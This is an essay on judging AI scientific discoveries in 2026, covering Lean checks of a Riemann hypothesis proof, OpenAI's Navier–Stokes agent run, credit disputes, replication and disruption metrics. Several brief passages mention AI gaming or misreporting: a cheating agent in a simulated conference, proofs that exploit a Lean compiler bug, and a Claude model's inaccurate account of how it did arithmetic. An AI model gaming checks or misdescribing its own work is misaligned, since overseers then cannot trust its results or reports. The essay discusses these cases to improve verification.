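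ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never differs from a known smooth estimate by more than a constant times √x × log x.

Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. A reader has to notice this and confirm that the extra condition doesn't change the meaning of the hypothesis.

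A bad definition can make a valid proof misleading. Suppose an author defined ζ by the sum alone. Mathlib sets such a sum to 0 where it has no finite value, so this function would be 0 at every point with a real part of 1 or less. The author could then "refute" the Riemann hypothesis with a short proof that the kernel would rightly accept.

The assessor also has to check the axioms, the assumptions a proof uses without proving them. Lean's three standard axioms allow a mathematician to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat equivalent objects as the same. An author can add more, including false ones, and Lean also counts a gap marked "sorry" as an axiom. A single Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

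Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. Researchers at the security company found that Lean gave two answers when asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position. By Lean's logical definition the piece was empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together, the two answers imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The researchers used this one for a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the blue marks that normally indicate a checked proof. The list of axioms revealed the problem because it contained a fourth axiom, which made Lean trust compiled code. The kernel had no flaw, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

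*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the developers' Lean Language Reference, recommends a stricter procedure for proofs that might exploit such bugs, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. That is sensible, given the cheating agent in DeepMind's simulated conference. First, someone trustworthy writes a file containing only the statement. A tool called comparator confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. Several independently written kernels then check an exported copy of the proof. A false theorem could still pass if all the kernels shared a bug, if Lean's logic were inconsistent, or if the person who wrote the statement made a mistake.

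### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such release: whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the ordinary version, whether the files compile, whether they really prove that theorem, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel.

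The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four questions in the proof's favour. The theorem is Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the exported proof proves Mathlib's statement, and several kernels written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

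Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems need and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted the shorter version too.

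The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, but hardly anyone can follow the proof yet. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. Rubinstein's guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen intermediate claims without proof.

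On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who wrote it without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Readers can study Masullo's argument in ordinary mathematical prose but don't know whether it works, whereas they know that Alpöge's proof works and are still trying to find out why.

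### Laboratory findings have to wait

No kernel can check a claim about cells or metals, so other people have to repeat the experiment. King wants them to use different sites, instruments, materials and methods of analysis. Rerunning the experiment on the same equipment can reproduce the same mistake. King describes a project that used automated experiments to test published claims about breast cancer cells. Of 74 claims, 43 held up when the same team repeated the experiment, but only 22 held up when a different team or different cells were involved.

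Replication matters even more for AI systems because they can test so many ideas. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and, when there is no effect, wrongly reports one 5% of the time.

| | True findings | False alarms | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first experiment | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
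| After one replication | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After two replications | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

An announcement after the first experiment would probably be wrong, even if the system had done its statistics carefully. The later rows also assume that the replications are independent. If all the laboratories bought the same contaminated cells, replication would not remove the false alarms.

### Old answers to "open" problems

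A Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem is new. In August 2026, Claude completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic accurately called the work a formalisation.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

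GPT-5 had still done something useful, because old solutions can be very hard to find. They may use different terminology or appear in a paper about something else. Days earlier, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had accurately described one of the finds as the discovery that a problem listed as open had been solved 20 years before. The ten answers were correct, but they were not new, and the claim did not report them honestly.

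People also mistake known results for new ones. *Formalization of Erdős problems* records that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, solved Problem 987 on Bloom's list without knowing that Erdős had already solved it. An "open" label is more reliable when more people follow the problem. Mathematicians could easily have missed an earlier answer to an obscure question about sets of integers, but could hardly have missed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

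King would have the assessor search papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources available to the model. Anthropic did part of this for a smaller result about the zeta function in August 2026. It reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied how Claude's findings related to earlier work. Dates also matter when several groups are working on the same problem. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can understand.

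### A hypothesis in two days, or in ten years

The hardest cases combine known facts in a new way. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of AI agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it a question whose answer they had found after about ten years of work but had not yet published. The question was about certain pieces of DNA in bacteria that build their own virus-like shells. Biologists find the same pieces in very different species, and the team asked how they get from one species to another.

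The team's answer was that the shells attach to tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a shell that can use many kinds of tail can reach many species. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first within two days of receiving the question. The team's experiments supported it, and news reports said AI had solved a decade-old problem in 48 hours.

*New Scientist* then pointed out that the system had access to the team's 2023 paper on how this family of DNA elements spreads by taking tails from viruses. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

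Nobody had published the complete hypothesis, and King counts a combination of known facts as novel if it changes what people can predict, explain or do. But the step from "these elements steal tails" to "they steal tails from viruses of many species" is much shorter than a decade of work suggests. Much of that decade also went into experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. The team knew the answer when it wrote the question, so the wording may also have helped the co-scientist. Google could measure how much the 2023 paper contributed by asking the same question many times, with and without the paper.

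### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

To decide whether a discovery is the machine's own, King wants a record of who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, dealt with failures and interpreted the result. The record also has to show how important each human contribution was, because a person who supplies the decisive idea reduces the machine's credit, while one who refills a bottle of chemicals doesn't.

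The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe how a fluid of constant density moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

- u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and p is its pressure.
- ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, which tends to smooth the motion out.
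- f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Institute's official description gives four versions of the problem, and a proof of any one settles it. Under versions A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under versions C and D, a smooth force can make a smooth flow break down.

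OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had proved C and D, with a proof checked in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force drives a fluid from rest into a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without a force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

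OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest description of the run. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and switched to a more fully trained version of the model. They also used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, and the group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.

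That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars.

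OpenAI's account mentions no mathematics written by its researchers. They chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it and which ideas to circulate. They also suggested versions C and D to some groups, but this revealed less than it seems to, because they gave other groups the opposite suggestion. Passing on the Euler solution helped more, but the agents had found that solution themselves.

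Other mathematicians supplied much of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. They built flows from infinitely many layers that are each smooth but together blow up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found these papers without help.

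### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been pursuing the same strategy for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's models. They had a breakthrough on 15 August and published their results, including a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had chosen its direction after hearing about their work, and whether their private Codex sessions had played a role. He also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to exclude Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for Anthropic.

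OpenAI admits that the rumours prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it is possible, though unlikely, that data from the pair's sessions, stripped of identifying details, was used to improve its models. Scientific American reports that Bubeck said OpenAI solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but it also notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

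This similarity is weak evidence of copying, since both teams could have taken the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The different Euler proof is some evidence against copying. The rumour probably gave OpenAI more reason to think that spending millions of dollars on these problems might be worthwhile. That affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for choosing the problem, but it doesn't mean that anyone gave the agents the proof.

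### What Alpöge says Claude did

The main evidence for the Riemann proof is Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument starts from function fields, number systems in which mathematicians proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler proof. He built a function that equals zero many times over at each point he wanted to count, which limits how many points there can be. Counting these repeated zeros requires something like differentiation, and nobody knew how to differentiate whole numbers.

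Alpöge writes that he and Claude were combining two ideas from a simplified setting at his direction, and that he "guided us to the right situation" for applying them. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. They could imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros by linking many theta lifts in a chain. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says there were tens of contributions as surprising as this one and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

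By this account, Alpöge largely set the direction and Claude did most of the later work. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a competitor's work contributed too. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so his letter is not a neutral record, although he is giving away credit he could have kept. The letter also jokes about 250,000 pages, which is a reason not to read it as a careful log.

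*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) says that Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems. The writer, a number theorist, doesn't know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but suspects "some of both".

### Logs and reruns

A good log would settle part of this. It would contain every prompt and answer with its time, every document the agents opened, and a label for each human message, such as "encouragement", "correction" or "new idea". Readers could then look up when the chain of √X theta lifts first appeared and who wrote the messages leading up to it. Anthropic's report on its Fermat formalisation comes closer to this than most reports do. Anthropic says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement during the eleven-day run, but wrote no mathematics or Lean apart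 from the one-line statement of the theorem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Publishing them would let others judge how people steered the work, but only an audit of the training data could answer the question about Codex.

Reruns could show what would have happened without a particular contribution. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could remove the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa from the stored copy of the internet, or use a model trained without any customer data. For Riemann, another number theorist could work with the same version of Claude, and in a separate rerun Claude could work alone. All these reruns must use the original models without live web access, because any later model may have read the proofs.

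One way to turn the results into shares is the Shapley value, from the branch of mathematics called game theory. It averages what each partner adds when joining first and when joining second. With v as the chance of success, Claude's value is

½ × [v(Claude alone) + v(both) − v(Alpöge alone)]

Suppose, for illustration, that Claude alone would succeed 10% of the time, Alpöge alone never, and the two together 60% of the time. Claude's value is ½ × (0.1 + 0.6 − 0) = 0.35 and Alpöge's is 0.25, so Claude gets 58% of the credit. If neither could succeed alone, each would get half no matter who had the better ideas, so logs are needed as well as reruns.

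They are also expensive. Ten Navier–Stokes runs at $6.5 million each would cost $65 million. Even if all ten failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence limit.

Success on many different problems is a form of evidence that is easier to obtain. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, which mathematicians call "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results, while Torres cites *Quanta*'s count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. A single prompt gives people little room to steer, so these results are better evidence of autonomy than the Riemann proof, although the problems were less famous.

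An assessor also needs the number of failures to judge how reliable the system is. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it tried 20 problems in total at $2,000 each, each solution cost $4,000 on average. If it tried 1,000, the average was $200,000.

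| Criterion | Riemann proof, 2026 | Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | Fermat in Lean, 2026 | Erdős announcement, 2025 | Co-scientist's hypothesis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Strong: Lean proof | Strong: Lean proof | Strong: Lean proof | Strong: published proofs by people | Good: laboratory experiments |
| Independent verification | Yes, by several teams and kernels | Anyone can rerun the Lean check | Anyone can rerun the Lean check | Yes, in the older papers | Partial: the team tested its own idea |
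| Faithful communication | Partial: no complete readable proof | Mostly: OpenAI stated the use of a force and the doubt about data | Yes | No: Weil deleted the claim | Partial: early reports left out the 2023 paper |
| Novelty | Yes | Yes, using a published strategy | No | No | Partial: new combination of published facts |
| Machine's causal contribution | Large, exact share unknown | Large, with human steering | Nearly all of the Lean code | Finding the papers | Combining the facts |
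| Documented autonomy | Weak: one letter | Partial: company summary | Good: human input described | Weak | Partial: the team wrote the question |
| Repeatability | No rerun | No rerun, but the agents also solved an Euler problem | No rerun | Yes, as a literature search | Some success on other biomedical questions |

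## Deciding whether a discovery changes a field

An AI can make a correct, new discovery entirely on its own without changing its field's concepts. For centuries, mathematicians looked for a formula that solves every fifth-degree equation, like the school formula for quadratic ones. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists. A few years later, Évariste Galois worked out which equations do have one by studying the ways of swapping an equation's solutions that preserve the relations between them. He called such a collection of swaps a group. His work did more to change algebra's concepts than Abel's proof did. Groups now organise much of algebra, and physicists use them to classify particles.

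Hardly anyone could have known at the time how important Galois's work would become. He died in 1832, Joseph Liouville published the work in 1846, and it became standard only after Camille Jordan's textbook of 1870. An assessor in 1835 would have ranked Abel far above Galois. Anyone judging the AI discoveries of 2026 today is in a similar position.

### Solving within a framework and changing it

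The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990).

1. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
2. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted framework, which Boden called a conceptual space.
3. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the framework, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

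The co-scientist's hypothesis about borrowed virus tails was combinational, and AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are exploratory. One of Boden's examples of transformation is August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, made when chemists thought of carbon compounds as chains.

Whether a discovery belongs in Boden's third category depends on how the assessor defines the framework. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins pointed out in 2006 that transforming a framework is the same as exploring the larger space of possible frameworks. The Riemann proof explores the framework if that means modern number theory, but may well transform it if it means the set of known methods for attacking the Riemann hypothesis. To avoid arguing in circles, an assessor should name the rule that the discovery breaks. Special relativity, for example, broke the rule that all observers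 agree on which events are simultaneous.

In DeepMind's report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues list some of the most impressive things AI systems have done, which make useful test cases. The list includes the Navier–Stokes proof, faster ways to multiply matrices, ideas for reusing existing drugs and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. In each case, people already had the question and knew what would count as an answer.

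Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, try to define mathematically when a new concept is worth having. They first require it to save more effort than it costs:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summed over every task f in a family of tasks

- π is the new concept, and L(π) is the length of its definition.
- L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search of fixed size can find without the concept. It is infinite if the search finds none.
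- L′(f) is the same length when the search can use the concept.

They also require that some tasks that were out of reach come within reach.

Suppose a definition takes 500 lines and shortens each proof that uses it from 40 lines to 30. Over 20 proofs, the total rises from 800 lines to 1,100, so the concept isn't worth having. Over 100 proofs, the total falls from 4,000 lines to 3,500. The concept's value therefore depends on how much later work uses it. The tasks that would justify a concept may not exist yet when someone proposes it, a problem Cao and Yang call the "verifier gap".

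Their two requirements overlap because an unsolvable task counts as infinitely long. A concept that makes all such tasks solvable therefore meets the first requirement automatically. An assessor should apply that requirement only to tasks that people could already do.

Cao and Yang think current models get their concepts from training data and rarely add new ones on their own. King also describes getting machines to invent concepts as an unsolved problem, which researchers have worked on since the 1970s. One early program, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers. But Djajadikerta writes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that many of the program's concepts were already implicit in how it represented mathematics.

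### What mathematicians want from a proof

The first people to consult about whether a discovery has changed a field are the experts in it. But experts who agree on the facts about the Riemann proof can still reach opposite conclusions about whether it changed their field.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof nobody understands is not the advance mathematicians seek. For most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true, which others could then learn and build on. A proof also lets readers check a theorem themselves, at least in principle, instead of taking someone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want proofs to be intelligible, shareable and insightful, and 17 million lines of code are none of these. They add that formal proofs can still contain errors, but their main objection would apply even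 if every line were correct.

The Riemann proof passed Kevin Buzzard's four questions, but he agrees that understanding is lacking. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." So the dispute is about whether an answer without an explanation is progress.

It is at least some progress, because number theorists have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …" and can now drop the "if". Mathematicians also trusted large results that hardly anyone had checked alone, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages. De Toffoli and Duede concede that, in practice, mathematicians rely on one another for work outside their specialities.

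Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either. Readers could follow Alessandro Masullo's 940-page rival proof, but it proved nothing about the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls proof digestion. By this he means explaining a proof, refereeing it, publishing it and finding the "right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett quotes him calling this last step the most valuable part of the process. Tao expects proofs to become abundant, while journals and prizes were designed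 for a time when they were scarce.

Explanations of the Riemann proof began to appear within days. Besides Michael Rubinstein's long guide, McBurnett lists an interactive map linked to the Lean code and a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola marks the steps taken on trust. AI systems drafted much of this material. Tao thinks AI has a mixed record as an explainer so far, because it dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the interesting ones.

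De Toffoli and Duede's verdict may therefore hold in November 2026 but not a few years later. The most relevant work is an extension of the proof by the company Axiom, which within ten days applied the same method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields. Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems. If the chain of theta lifts keeps proving useful for other problems, it will begin to look like one of Cao and Yang's worthwhile concepts.

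By McBurnett's account, Levent Alpöge thinks the lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". He doesn't present the proof as a conceptual revolution.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT do see a turning point, but in how mathematicians work. They predict the end of a culture in which mathematicians compete to own theorems. (Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July but says he held his views before then.) Such a change could alter a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, which includes a field's standards as well as its concepts. If mathematicians come to treat a question as closed when software has checked a proof that no person has read, AI will have changed the standard of proof. There is a partial precedent in the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, for which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang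 Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians argued then about whether that counted as a proof.

Experts are often wrong at first about whether a discovery will change their field, both when they reject it and when they praise it. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's continental drift for about fifty years after he proposed it in 1912. In the 1970s, enthusiasts compared catastrophe theory, a way of describing sudden changes, to the invention of calculus, but interest in it soon faded. Asking experts whether a result is revolutionary is less informative than asking which concept they now use or teach differently. An expert who can't name one may just be impressed by how hard the problem was.

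### Counting citations

The disruption index replaces opinions with a count. The sociologists Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the idea in 2017 for patents, and other researchers applied it to papers. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. A common version of the index is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

- i is the number of later papers that cite the discovery but nothing in its reference list.
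- j is the number that cite the discovery and at least one work in its reference list.
- k is the number that cite at least one work in its reference list but not the discovery.

D lies between −1 and 1. If 60 later papers cite only the discovery, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 120 cite only its sources, then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2. The discovery has displaced some earlier work, but most later papers still build on its sources without citing it.

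Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from each work's first five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scored −0.22, because people who used its method for calculating how electrons behave kept citing the theory behind it. Kohn won a Nobel Prize for that line of work, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. This finding received wide attention as a sign that science was slowing down.

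In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the decline to missing data. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, it can't show which later papers cite that paper's sources. In the example above, all 80 citing papers would then count towards i, while j and k would be zero, and D would jump from 0.2 to 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes them look more disruptive than they were. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they adjust for this, and the dispute continues.

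This error is especially likely with AI discoveries. If a database listed the Riemann proof's Lean code as a publication with no references, the proof would get the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cited it.

The score also depends on citation habits unrelated to the discovery. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a standard textbook that 1,000 other papers cite. If none of those papers cites the discovery, k rises to 1,120 and D falls to 40/1,200, or about 0.03. If AI systems write more of the later papers and list background sources more thoroughly than people do, papers will move from i to j. Moving 30 of the 60 papers in i would lower the original score from 0.2 to (30 − 50)/200 = −0.1.

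Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that submissions to the main preprint server for high-energy theory grew by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Because the number of papers is rising so fast, scores from 2026 may not be comparable with older ones. With a five-year window, the Riemann proof won't have a full score until late 2031.

### Waiting for a prize

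Alfred Nobel's will asks for prizes for work done "during the preceding year", but the committees usually wait much longer. *Growing time lag threatens Nobels* (Fortunato et al., 2014) reports that before 1940 only about 11% of physics prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery. Since 1985 the share has been 60% in physics, 52% in chemistry and 45% in medicine.

Nobel committees wait partly out of caution. The 1926 prize in medicine went to Johannes Fibiger for reporting that a parasitic worm causes cancer in rats, which turned out to be wrong. Committees also wait because some theories can't be tested until the right instrument exists. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their work on the origin of particle masses in 1964 and received the prize in 2013, after physicists had detected the Higgs boson. The committees can be quick when a result is easy to check. AlphaFold's makers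 waited only four years after its blind test.

If the pattern since 1985 holds, a physics discovery that will eventually win a prize has only about a 40% chance of winning it within 20 years. So if no AI discovery has won a prize by 2035, that would be very weak evidence that none deserved one.

Winning a Nobel Prize isn't good evidence of a paradigm change. The prize for the Higgs boson followed a detection that confirmed the existing theory of particles. Einstein's prize was for explaining the photoelectric effect, and the committee deliberately avoided relativity, which some of its members still doubted. The Clay Institute's Millennium prizes are even weaker evidence, because they reward answers to questions that mathematicians had already stated.

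These delays also matter for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016. He wanted an AI system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and perhaps win one, by 2050. King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. But a system could make a worthy discovery decades before winning a prize for it, and it could meet the goal with a series of advances like AlphaFold, without replacing any field's basic concepts.

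### A machine that explains itself

Sam Altman and the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, agreed on a different test at an event in Berlin in September 2025. Deutsch doubted that language models were on the way to real intelligence. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said this would convince him.

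They were discussing whether a machine can be truly intelligent, but the example would also be a paradigm-level discovery. General relativity treats space and time as smooth, while quantum mechanics describes everything else in terms of probabilities and discrete amounts. A theory that covers both would probably have to change the concepts of at least one of them.

The test assumes that someone can tell whether the machine has succeeded. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that researchers already say they have worked out a new approach to quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra, but neither an experiment nor a proof checker can test it. Quantum-gravity effects should become strong at energies around 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, and the most powerful particle accelerator reaches about 10⁴ billion electronvolts. Physicists hope for indirect signs at lower energies but have found none.

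A plausible account of how a discovery was made is also easier to produce than an accurate one. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model how it had added two numbers. Its answer described the carry-the-one method taught in school, but their analysis of its internal workings showed that it had used a different method. An assessor should check the machine's account against its logs, which would also show who chose the problem. Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people supplied both the problems and the history of earlier work on them for the mathematical results of September and October 2026.

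In a more practical version, the assessor could teach the explanation to a group of physicists and then give them related problems that the machine had never discussed. If the group solved more of these problems than colleagues who had seen only the final equations, they would have learned a usable concept from the explanation.

A real breakthrough might fail even this version of the test. At a talk covered by Physics World, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz suggested that people may be unable to understand a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess. But physicists can use a theory without fully understanding it. They have disagreed for a century about what quantum mechanics means, yet they use it to design lasers and computer chips. The test should therefore measure what people can do with a theory, not whether they feel they understand it.

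### Mathematics, physics and biology in late 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within hours or days. Physicists now use the same models for calculations. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a Turkish physicist whose doctoral thesis had taken a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced its core in 10 hours. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas now gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers each day to check for mistakes, and it returns comments on almost all of them.

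Such work can also lead to new results. In February 2026, Andrew Strominger and colleagues published one they had found with ChatGPT, which Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) calls a significant discovery. It showed that certain interactions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, don't vanish in some special cases, although physicists had often assumed that they do. This corrected an assumption without changing the underlying theory. The physics blog 4gravitons makes a similar distinction about another AI result, which cost about $1,000 and was a significant next step in an existing research programme. The blog argues that this result shows a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

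The biggest result so far is on the border between physics and mathematics. Yang–Mills theories describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, and one of the Millennium problems asks for a proof that such a theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, existence. According to Huxiu, the proof is 1,147 pages long and has passed review, but physicists see it as confirming what they already assumed, and critics say OpenAI overstated its importance. As 4gravitons explains, the lack of a proof rarely mattered to physicists, because they use well-tested approximations and simulations.

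Mathematical physicists have more reason to be excited. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes for Quantum Field Theory, Partially Solving Yang-Mills Millennium Problem* (2026) reports that two breakthroughs have revived a dormant area and that researchers are changing how they work to try to keep up. The same proof can therefore be routine for one community and a turning point for a smaller neighboring one, so an assessor has to say which field a discovery is supposed to change.

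Even a perfect proof can't establish a new theory of nature. Marcela Carena, who heads Canada's Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics, says a theory has to be tested against nature because it can be entirely consistent and still be wrong (quoted in Chang, 2026, *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times report). AI systems can produce consistent theories much faster than physicists can build the accelerators and telescopes to test them.

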